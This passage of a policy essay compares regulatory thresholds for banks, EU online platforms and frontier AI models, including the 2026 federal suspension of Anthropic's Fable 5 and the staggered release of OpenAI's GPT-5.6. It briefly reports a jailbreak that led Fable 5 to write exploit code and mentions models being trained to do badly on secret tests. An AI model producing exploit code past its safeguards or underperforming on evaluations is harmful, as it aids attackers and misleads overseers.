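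The main attempt was a 2023 capital proposal for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. It would have raised requirements for the affected companies by an estimated 16%, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. A 2024 version reduced the increase to 9% for the largest banks. The Federal Reserve adopted neither, and by December 2026 it was preparing to finalize another revision.

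The thresholds may now rise. In June 2026 Bowman told lawmakers that the Federal Reserve was updating them "to reflect economic growth and inflation" (Roland, 2026, *US Fed updating regulatory, supervisory thresholds, Bowman says*). Later that month, Walker (2026, *Fed tailoring review could ease requirements for six banks*) named Deutsche Bank's US business and American Express among those with most to gain. By October, the Federal Reserve was planning to let banks grow larger before tougher standards applied (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). On 1 December Bowman described a proposal, still in development, to adjust dollar thresholds every five years in rules that the Federal Reserve writes alone. It is not yet clear whether this would include the $100 billion and $250 billion figures in the 2019 rules.

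Inflation is a good argument for adjusting the thresholds somewhat. If prices rise by 3% a year, a bank with $80 billion in assets that only keeps pace with inflation will reach $100 billion in under eight years without becoming any riskier. But inflation does not explain the growth of SVB, which tripled in size in two years.

Only Congress can change the statutory thresholds or end the compulsory stress tests for banks in the band. The Federal Reserve can set a higher threshold to exempt banks above $250 billion from certain standards, but only after the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommends it.

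### Why the band did not protect SVB

The Federal Reserve could have imposed the full LCR on SVB individually once SVB entered the band. By the summer of 2022 it also had good grounds for a safety-and-soundness finding, because SVB was repeatedly failing its own liquidity stress tests. SVB nevertheless stayed under the ordinary Category IV rules until it collapsed.

Using the power would have meant singling out one bank for a requirement that the Board had recently decided banks of its size did not need. Supervisors who were reluctant to lower a rating were unlikely to propose that. Any safeguard that depends on a regulator's initiative has this problem, including the European Commission's power to designate AI models. Besides legal power, the regulator needs staff who notice the case in time and leaders who will support them when they raise it.

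An automatic threshold would have removed the need for that decision, but not the need for enforcement. The internal liquidity stress test applied to SVB automatically, and the bank's shortfall broke the rule. But supervisors accepted SVB's description of the shortfall as "operational" and did not order the bank to fix it immediately.

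## Thresholds that cannot be rebutted: ChatGPT in the EU, and the California and New York AI laws

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs how online services handle illegal and harmful content, places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The European Commission must designate any service that reaches that number, whereas the Federal Reserve could have imposed stricter rules on Silicon Valley Bank and chose not to. The Commission cannot exempt a service because its provider shows that it is harmless, or designate a smaller one because it looks dangerous.

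The California and New York AI laws set fixed thresholds for models at 10^26 operations of training compute. Neither law includes a way to rebut the threshold or a designation power.

### The 45 million threshold

The DSA sets its user threshold at a tenth of the EU's population, and the Commission must adjust the number if the population changes by 5% or more. The threshold is based on reach because a service with that many users can spread illegal products or false information to more people than a small one can, whatever its provider intends.

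Designated services must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, pay for an independent audit every year, give researchers access to some of their data, keep a public archive of their advertisements and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of what compliance costs a single large platform, ranging from $150 million to €260 million a year.

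By November 2026 the European Commission had listed 28 designated services, including Wikipedia, with 151 million monthly users. A nonprofit encyclopedia probably has as good a case as any service that it does not need the extra duties, but the DSA provides no way to make that case.

To lose its designation, a service must fall below 45 million users. The Commission ended the designation of Stripchat, a pornography site, in May 2025 after finding that it was below this threshold, and the extra duties stopped four months later. Stripchat's operator still wants the original designation annulled and told EU judges that newer data show the site never had enough users, according to *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation* (Brandstätter, 2025).

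### Amazon's argument for a rebuttal

Amazon did not deny that its online store was above the threshold. It argued that the threshold was unlawful, partly because the EU could have used qualitative criteria or a rebuttable presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act. It added that assessing each platform individually would not have burdened the Commission much, because so few are large enough to qualify.

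The General Court of the European Union rejected this in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). The Commission had considered qualitative criteria when it drafted the law and decided that they would make designation slower, costlier and less certain. Amazon did not dispute that the process would have been longer and costlier. The court found this sufficient because a slower process would have delayed the safeguards and used resources the Commission needed for its other DSA tasks.

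Amazon also tried to show that marketplaces are not dangerous in the relevant way. It made three main points:

- Marketplaces do not form a "system" as banks do, so trouble at one does not spread to others. The court answered that the DSA is concerned with risks to society as a whole, not with contagion between firms.
- Sellers of illegal goods mostly use small marketplaces, because large ones protect their reputations. The court noted that Amazon accepted that marketplaces of any size can carry such goods, and that a large one exposes more people to them.
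- Amazon already checks what sellers post. The court held that effective checks in the past do not rule out harm in the future while the platform still has 45 million users.

The last answer resembles the Commission's refusal to accept a developer's safeguards as grounds for a rebuttal under the AI Act.

The judgment establishes that a fixed threshold is lawful, not that it is the best design. EU judges will strike down such a choice only if it is "manifestly inappropriate", and they said that the existence of a less burdensome alternative would not be enough. Amazon's point about cost has some merit. The Commission has designated 28 services in more than three years, few enough that it could have heard each of them. The point about delay is harder to answer, because every large platform would have had a reason to file.

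Amazon has appealed the ruling, as Tar (2026) reports in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. The Commission has also appealed, arguing that the judges should not have let Amazon challenge some of the DSA's provisions, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026).

### Who counts as a user

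Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed its user count. It sells its own goods and also lets other sellers use its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA, because it involves displaying other people's information. More than 83 million people a month used the whole site, but Zalando said only about 30 million should count, based on other sellers' share of sales.

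The General Court dismissed Zalando's case in September 2025. Zalando could not tell which visitors had seen other sellers' information, according to the press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025). The Commission could therefore treat all 83 million as having seen it. A sales figure did not help Zalando, because a person can look at a seller's product without buying it.

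This works rather like a small rebuttable presumption inside a fixed threshold. The Commission starts from the total, and the provider can reduce it with reliable data about who saw what. Zalando lost because it had no such data, much as ByteDance lost because it lacked good evidence. Unlike ByteDance, Zalando could contest only the number of users, so it would have lost even if it had proved that its site was perfectly safe.

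The DSA lets the Commission adopt detailed rules for counting users, but the Commission has not done so. Zalando argued that this left the law too uncertain to apply, and the court disagreed. A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) explains that legal certainty requires clear rules but does not require them to remove all doubt, and that providers are responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not undercount their users.

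Counting methods vary widely. Many platforms count only visitors who stay for a minimum time, which ranges from 3 to 45 seconds, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*. Zalando used 10 seconds. A provider cannot exclude visitors for having no account, buying nothing or refusing cookies. If it cannot separate people from bots without processing more personal data, it has to count the bots.

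How users are counted doesn't matter for a service with 300 million of them, but it can decide whether a service near the threshold is designated. Roblox, a gaming platform that the Commission designated in August 2026, reported 46.6 million users, and the pornography site XNXX is on the list with exactly 45 million. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who had not logged in. A slightly longer minimum stay might have kept Roblox off the list, though a provider that chose one for that purpose would risk breaking the rule against underestimating. Providers well below the threshold often publish no figure and state only that they have fewer than 45 million users. The court noted this practice without criticizing it.

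### Is a chatbot a search engine?

OpenAI publishes a count for "ChatGPT search", the feature that looks things up on the web, and not for ChatGPT as a whole.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first figure, which Search Engine Land reported, was 3.7 million short of the threshold. ChatGPT as a whole must have had at least as many users as its search feature, and probably more, so a count of the whole service might have passed the threshold six months earlier. The second figure, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2025, was well over twice the threshold. A Commission spokesperson said that month that an assessment had begun and had to be done "on a case by case basis", according to Euronews (2025).

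That phrase is odd in a law designed to avoid case-by-case judgment. It arose because the threshold applies only to online platforms and online search engines, and the EU adopted the DSA before ChatGPT existed. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* quotes the full definition of a search engine, three parts of which matter here: the service must be an "intermediary service", let users search "in principle, all websites", and return results "in any format" in which they can find related information.

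The last part favors designation, since a written answer is a format. Verfassungsblog contributors relied on it in February 2026, arguing that a chatbot does a search engine's job by reading the relevant websites for the user. The second part is harder to meet, because ChatGPT answers many questions without searching anything. The first is the hardest, because an intermediary carries or stores other people's information, whereas a chatbot composes its own text. The contributors suggested that ChatGPT qualifies because it stores users' feedback, but people who type a question are not mainly asking OpenAI to store something for them.

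The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. In its announcement, reposted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that can respond to prompts "including by searching the web", and concluded that it therefore qualifies. The Commission had not published the full decision by early November, so outsiders could not see how it dealt with the intermediary question.

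It is also unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The Commission's list names the service as "ChatGPT", but the user count beside it is for search alone. Il Sole 24 Ore points out that only some of ChatGPT's features resemble a search engine, and that the Commission might apply the DSA to those features or to the whole service. A risk assessment limited to search would cover misleading answers about the news, for example, but might leave out people who use ChatGPT for emotional support and never trigger a web search.

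Some press reports gave OpenAI's compliance deadline as the end of November 2026, and others as the end of December. The Commission's announcement allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027".

### How much time the number saved

Amazon published its store's user count on 17 February 2023. The Commission sent preliminary findings five days later and designated the store on 25 April, 67 days after publication. The Commission did not have to assess how dangerous the store was, and the designation took effect even though Amazon could still challenge it in court.

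Designating ChatGPT took more than ten months from its first user count above the threshold. The Commission had hoped to finish in the first quarter of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*. Officials were still working on the classification in late April, when OpenAI published its figure of 159 million users (Brandstätter, 2026, *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*). No one seriously disputed the user numbers during that time.

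A fixed threshold therefore saves time only on deciding whether a service is large enough. The threshold settled this for ChatGPT on the first day, and the Commission spent the rest of the time deciding whether ChatGPT was the kind of service the law covers. Regulators also have to decide this under laws with presumptions, as the disputes over the App Store and Facebook Marketplace showed. But scope matters more under a fixed threshold, because a firm that has no other defense will put all its effort into arguing that the law does not apply to it.

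### California's and New York's 10^26 operations

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can be adapted to many tasks) trained using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the figure at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, also used the 10^26 figure.

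The compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification. Unlike the Commission's guidelines, the statute does not mention compute used to generate synthetic data. A company is a "frontier developer" if it has trained such a model, or started to, and has itself used, or intends to use, that much compute. A business that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model should therefore not be covered.

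Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 4 × 10^13, or 2.4 × 10^25 operations. Even if reinforcement learning doubled this, the total would be 4.8 × 10^25. The EU's presumption would apply to this model, but its developer would not be a frontier developer under California's law.

Under a second test, a frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues from any business above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A retailer with billions in sales would be large from its first frontier model. The test protects small companies from the heavier duties, but because it uses the previous year's revenue, it can be slow to cover a company that grows quickly. A start-up whose revenue jumped from $300 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not be large until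 January 2028.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered developers based on their spending on compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

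Federal law does not appear to have displaced either statute as of early December 2026. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, so displacing these laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that they conflict with the Constitution or existing federal law.

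### Which duties follow the model

In California, some duties apply to every frontier developer and others only to large ones, but most of these duties also depend on the particular model.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Publish a basic report at release, with intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | Each new or substantially modified frontier model |
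| Add a summary of catastrophic risk assessments to that report | Large frontier developers | The same models |
| Send the state summaries of risks from using models internally | Large frontier developers | Their frontier models |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Incidents involving frontier models |
| Protect safety staff who report serious dangers | All frontier developers | The developer as an employer |

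A company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer from then on, but its next model does not automatically count as a frontier model. If the next model took 8 × 10^25 operations, the company could release it without the report, even if it was the most capable model in the world. The company's published framework would not have to cover that model, and a theft of the model's weights would not count as a critical safety incident. A company whose models had all used 8 × 10^25 operations or fewer would have no duties under the law.

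### Anthropic's figures

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their compute had usually been too high. Until December 2026, this gap might have looked small, since most people assumed that leading models took far more than 10^26 operations.

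*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, quotes a passage saying that "[i]n many cases they used considerably less". It also mentions a later clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the main run, so California's broader way of counting would not lift these models over the threshold.

"Most" leaves room for exceptions, and one reply to the post guessed that the largest models, in the Mythos and Fable lines, had used more. If so, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one. The company evidently thinks SB 53 applies to it, since it published a compliance framework before the law took effect. But the duties that depend on the model would still not apply to most of its 2026 releases.

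This is serious under-inclusion. Drafters expect a threshold to miss a few odd cases, such as a small model with an unusual skill in biology, but one that misses frontier models from a leading developer no longer tracks what it was meant to measure. The evidence comes only from Anthropic, which may be more efficient than its rivals, so it doesn't show that most frontier models are below 10^26. But those rivals have a strong commercial incentive to find the same efficiencies.

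The public probably loses little information for now, because Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models whether or not a law requires them. But a developer has no duty to publish such reports for a model below the threshold, so it could stop publishing them or publish one only after release. Neither state's regulator could respond by designating the model, even if the danger were clear.

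The lack of a rebuttal is less of a problem in the California and New York laws. A developer that trains a mediocre model with more than 10^26 operations has to publish a report, and a large developer also has to publish a framework. This costs far less than the audits and fees under the DSA, so a company would save little by winning an exemption, and a state agency would need expert staff to judge its evidence. Accepting some over-inclusion seems sensible when the duties are this light.

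### Certainty for whom?

SB 53 applies more quickly than even the DSA because no official has to designate anyone. A developer can work out whether the law will cover it before spending any money on training. There is no designation decision to delay, lobby against or challenge in court, and no regulator can single out one company's model for political reasons. These are substantial advantages, given the long disputes over TikTok, MetLife and cloud computing.

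But only the developer knows for certain whether a model crosses the threshold. SB 53 does not require a company to tell the state how much compute it used to train a model, and California publishes no list of frontier models like the Commission's list of large platforms. An outsider who sees a new model without a report cannot tell whether the developer has broken the law or the model was below the threshold. Kaplan's figures, for example, surprised people who follow training compute closely. Under the DSA, providers also count their own users, but they have to publish the counts or at least declare that they are below 45 million.

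Forty-five million users will still be about a tenth of the EU's population in 2030, and the DSA has a rule for adjusting the threshold if that proportion changes. Nothing ties the threshold of 10^26 operations to frontier models, so as algorithms improve it will cover fewer of them, unless developers keep using more compute.

California's legislature foresaw the problem and required the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider, among other things, whether developers could tell in advance that a new definition would apply to them and whether outsiders could verify it. The department cannot change the threshold itself. An amendment passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, more than a year after Kaplan's article. New York's threshold is also set by statute and will take effect four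 weeks after Anthropic disclosed how many of its models fall below it.

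## US federal intervention in AI releases in 2026: discretion without a published threshold

Unlike California and New York, the federal government has acted on AI models without a published threshold. In June 2026 it restricted new models from Anthropic and OpenAI within two weeks of each other, and no statute written for the purpose specified when to do so.

### The June executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to selected partners. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to set up two things.

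One is a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, decides after consulting other officials how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The other is a voluntary framework that lets a developer:

- ask the government whether a model under development is covered
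- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it
- work with the government to choose those partners

The 30-day period comes before the release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer. Section 3 does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, and under section 5 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

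### Anthropic's models go offline

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners for defensive security work. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department directive barring all foreign nationals from using either version, whether abroad, in the United States or on the company's staff.

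The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Willison's script, which sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, stopped getting answers at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the directive arrived (Willison, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around the model's safeguards, but it had received only verbal evidence of one.

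Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that many weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. The company had an interest in that result, and the government may have had evidence it did not share. But Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extremely strong.

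Anthropic worked with the government on a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 was available to the public again the next day. By then Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to help test them, and computing power for research.

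This resembles the cure step in the Financial Stability Oversight Council's 2026 proposal, except that Anthropic had to withdraw its product before it had a chance to fix the problem.

### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department relied on export control law. It used an "is informed" notice, by which the department privately tells a particular company that it now needs a license for a particular kind of export. The notice works much like a designation, except that it is not based on a general threshold or published test for dangerous AI models.

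Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the legal basis novel and uncertain. The regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals and did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable 5 would serve.

A second difficulty is that giving access to foreigners inside the United States counts as an export only if the company "releases" technology or source code to them. A person using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its code or weights, and the department has said that potential access to technology alone is not a release. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

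The department could reply that a foreign competitor with access can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. That risk is real, but according to the essay, the rules already allow a similar one. Sharing the machine-readable form of a program with a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

Export controls were also poorly suited to the apparent concern, because an American criminal can use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal can. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the directive would have left Fable 5 available to every US citizen, and the jailbreak would still have worked.

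Anthropic objected publicly but complied and negotiated. One of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to have the directive cancelled (The Next Web, 2026). Legion mainly claimed that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). The Act exempts most decisions under it from the usual judicial review of agency action, so a challenger generally has to show that the government lacked the power to act or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which probably left the court with little to decide.

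### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI had more warning than Anthropic. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), it had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month and knew it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected such severe limits. On 26 June it released the model to about 20 companies. The administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6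 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* reports that officials were to approve customers case by case, without clear eligibility criteria.

OpenAI told its users that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a broad launch.

The government made a request and cited no legal power, so OpenAI had no formal decision to challenge. In principle it could have refused, but it had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market in one evening and had good reason to think its own models could be next.

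### Voluntary review or licensing?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps amount to licensing in practice and that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. Critics on the right agree, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the executive order as an involuntary preapproval system presented as voluntary.

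Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A White House official later denied that the government approves releases, in a CNBC report reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The report also cites two people who said that officials had begun to dictate which companies got early access, although the order describes choosing partners as a collaboration.

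The official is legally right, because no law requires a developer to get permission. Just Security notes that the order cites no statute that would allow the President to require it. But "de facto licensing" is a fair description of June and July, when the public could not use two companies' models until the government agreed. It is harder to say how the system has worked since then, because the government has kept the framework secret.

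### What is known about the framework

On 4 August, officials went through the finished framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that a month later the companies were still relying largely on memory of its contents.

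The best public account of which models the framework covers is Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings. They said that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define "state of the art". National security risks seem broader than the cyber capabilities in the executive order, so a developer whose model is strong in biology but weak at hacking cannot be sure whether the model is covered.

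Leaving out open models is a surprising choice, because a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) was still asking in October which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The NSA's threshold is classified, and the government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

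Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and then sued. The two sides agreed on a narrower request in September, but the government still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the refusal on 30 October came with an index of 30 withheld records, totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July.

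The government withheld that document partly under the exemption for classified information. But according to The Next Web, an official had indicated in August that the framework was unclassified but that the White House would not "broadcast" it. Both could be true if part of the document is classified, such as a passage on the NSA's threshold, but the government would then need a different reason to withhold the rest.

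Outsiders have also lost a source of information about the models themselves. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order.

### The case for discretion

A government with this much discretion can act quickly. Fable 5 was offline within hours, whereas the European Commission has spent more than a year deciding whether to designate two cloud services. That speed would have mattered if the jailbreak had allowed serious attacks on hospitals or power grids.

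Discretion also lets the government respond to dangers that no numerical threshold would catch. A model's training compute doesn't change when someone finds a way around its safeguards. Even a good capability test before release could miss the problem if the safeguards still worked then.

Some of the evidence has to stay secret because publishing a working jailbreak would help people use it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that criticizes the framework's secrecy, accepts that the government should not publish details that could help attackers. The same reasoning supports keeping the test questions secret. Doing so also stops developers from training their models to do badly on them.

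The NSA's threshold may also be a better measure than compute. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government test of dangerous capability is a stronger basis for reviewing models than the compute threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. Such a test could catch efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the process is set out in statute, transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

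### The case against it

These arguments support a power to act first and explain soon afterwards, but they do not justify controls that lasted 18 days without published reasons. Secrecy is also a weak excuse here, because Anthropic eventually reviewed the Amazon report with the government. If officials had shown Anthropic the report on 11 June, it could have tested the other models and started work on a filter before anyone lost access.

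The government also treated companies unevenly. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce everything in the report, yet it stayed on the market. Open-source developers were largely absent from the preview of the framework, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that keeping the rules private favors the large companies that have read them. Semafor reported industry concern that firms not briefed on the framework might stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them. In that case, the government would examine the best-connected companies and miss the others.

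Political leverage is the most serious concern, because the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. In February and March it had labeled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record supporting those actions "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

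Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* said it was hard to tell whether the June directive was a safety decision or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked. There is no public proof of retaliation, and the government restored the models within three weeks. But without published criteria, officials who act in good faith have no easy way to prove that they did. Cato makes the same point about approvals, which people may attribute to favoritism.

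### The missing parts of a hybrid trigger

The federal approach consists of little more than a form of designation, which it splits between two agencies without linking the two parts.

| | NSA's "covered frontier model" | Commerce's notice to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Exists or is in preparation, but classified | None |
| Public criteria | "Advanced cyber capabilities" | None for AI models |
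| Reasons given to the company | No public requirement | No specific details in the letter |
| Chance to rebut | No published procedure | Negotiation, after the models were offline |
| Burden and standard of proof | Not published | None stated |
| Legal effect | None in the order | Immediate license requirement |
| Court review | The order creates no enforceable rights | Narrow |

The NSA decides whether a model is covered, but its decision creates no legal duty. Commerce can impose a duty whether or not the model is covered, and it did so in June, before the NSA's threshold was due. A developer that learned the unpublished threshold and kept its model below it could still receive an export control notice.

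The lack of a published number does not fully explain this. The Financial Stability Oversight Council has no numerical threshold either, but it ordinarily has to give a firm written reasons and the chance of a hearing, and MetLife used the Council's public guidance against it in court. A developer cannot use a framework this way if it has seen the framework only in a meeting.

Some of the gaps would be easy to fill without revealing secrets. Tech Policy Press proposes that officials keep the tests classified but publish screening criteria based on compute or capability, and update them over time, so that developers know whether the government will review their models. Conner wants Congress to let the President restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

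## Setting the threshold, the burden and the standard of proof for AI

A legislature that wanted to fill the gaps in the federal approach would have to set a numerical threshold, decide who must prove what, and say how convincing the proof must be. Existing triggers differ widely on these points.

| Trigger | Number | Effect of crossing it | Burden and standard of proof | Power below it | Time taken | Use so far |
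|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US merger presumption (1963) | Market share of about 30% | Presumption that the merger is unlawful | Merging firms, with evidence "clearly showing" no harm | Government can sue without the presumption | Length of a lawsuit | The Philadelphia banks' rebuttal failed |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Presumption of high-impact capabilities, with immediate duties | Provider must "demonstrate" no systemic risk; Commission must justify a designation | Designation under Annex XIII | No deadline for either decision | No publicly known rebuttal or designation |
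| EU Digital Markets Act | Turnover or market value, plus 45 million end users and 10,000 business users | Presumption of gatekeeper status | Firm must rebut with "a high degree of plausibility"; Commission must prove its case below the numbers | Designation after a market investigation | About 2 months for TikTok, over 12 for cloud services | At least five services escaped by rebuttal; one designation below the numbers |
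| FSOC (nonbank firms) | None since 2019 | Before 2019, a closer look | Council, with reasons that survive "arbitrary and capricious" review | Designation of any eligible firm | About 17 months for MetLife's final stage | Four designations, none since 2014 |
| US bank rules | $250 billion in assets | Enhanced standards | Federal Reserve must find a standard appropriate | Extra standards from $100 billion | 21 months in the band for SVB, with no individual action | Rules for whole classes of banks |
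| EU Digital Services Act | 45 million monthly users | Compulsory designation | Provider can dispute only the count, with reliable data | None | 67 days for Amazon's store, over 10 months for ChatGPT | 28 designated services |
| California and New York AI laws | 10^26 operations | Automatic duties | No rebuttal | None | Immediate | No decisions needed |
| US federal action in 2026 | Classified | No legal duty | None published | Export controls on any model | Hours to impose, 18 days to lift | One directive to Anthropic, one request to OpenAI |

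The regimes differ most when the regulator does nothing. Under the AI Act and in California, the safeguards still apply to a model above the threshold, whereas none apply to a nonbank financial firm, however large it is.

Firms also seem to attempt rebuttals only where trying benefits them. Several have succeeded under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), where an investigation delays the duties. No provider is known to have tried under the AI Act, where the duties continue while a rebuttal is assessed, though enforcement began only a few months ago.

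Regulators have rarely used their powers to act below a numerical threshold. The only one that acted within hours, the US Commerce Department, had no published threshold or criteria to apply.

### What the two kinds of error cost

Whether rebuttal and designation are worth having depends on how often they lead to mistakes and how much harm those mistakes do. As an invented example, suppose developers release 100 models. Twenty are above the compute threshold, and 15 of those are dangerous. The other 80 are below it, and 4 of those are dangerous. Applying the safeguards to a harmless model causes a loss of 1, and failing to apply them to a dangerous model causes a loss of 10.

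A fixed threshold burdens 5 harmless models and misses 4 dangerous ones, so it costs 5 × 1 + 4 × 10 = 45.

If a rebuttal procedure frees 60% of the harmless models above the threshold but also, by mistake, 10% of the dangerous ones, the total rises to 57. Freeing 3 harmless models lowers it by 3, but freeing an average of 1.5 dangerous models raises it by 15.

Designation does better. If the regulator finds and designates half the dangerous models below the threshold, it reduces losses by 20. If it also designates 2% of the 76 harmless ones by mistake, that adds about 1.5.

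| Design | Harmless models burdened | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 5 | 4 | 45 |
| With rebuttal | 2 | 5.5 | 57 |
| With designation | 6.5 | 2 | 26.5 |
| With both | 3.5 | 3.5 | 38.5 |

Rebuttal lowers the total only if

h × H > d × D × m

Here H and D are the numbers of harmless and dangerous models above the threshold, h and d are the shares of each that rebuttal exempts, and m is the harm from a missed danger divided by the harm from a needless burden. In the example, 0.6 × 5 has to exceed d × 15 × 10, so rebuttal does more good than harm only if it exempts fewer than 2% of the dangerous models.

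#### When rebuttal wins

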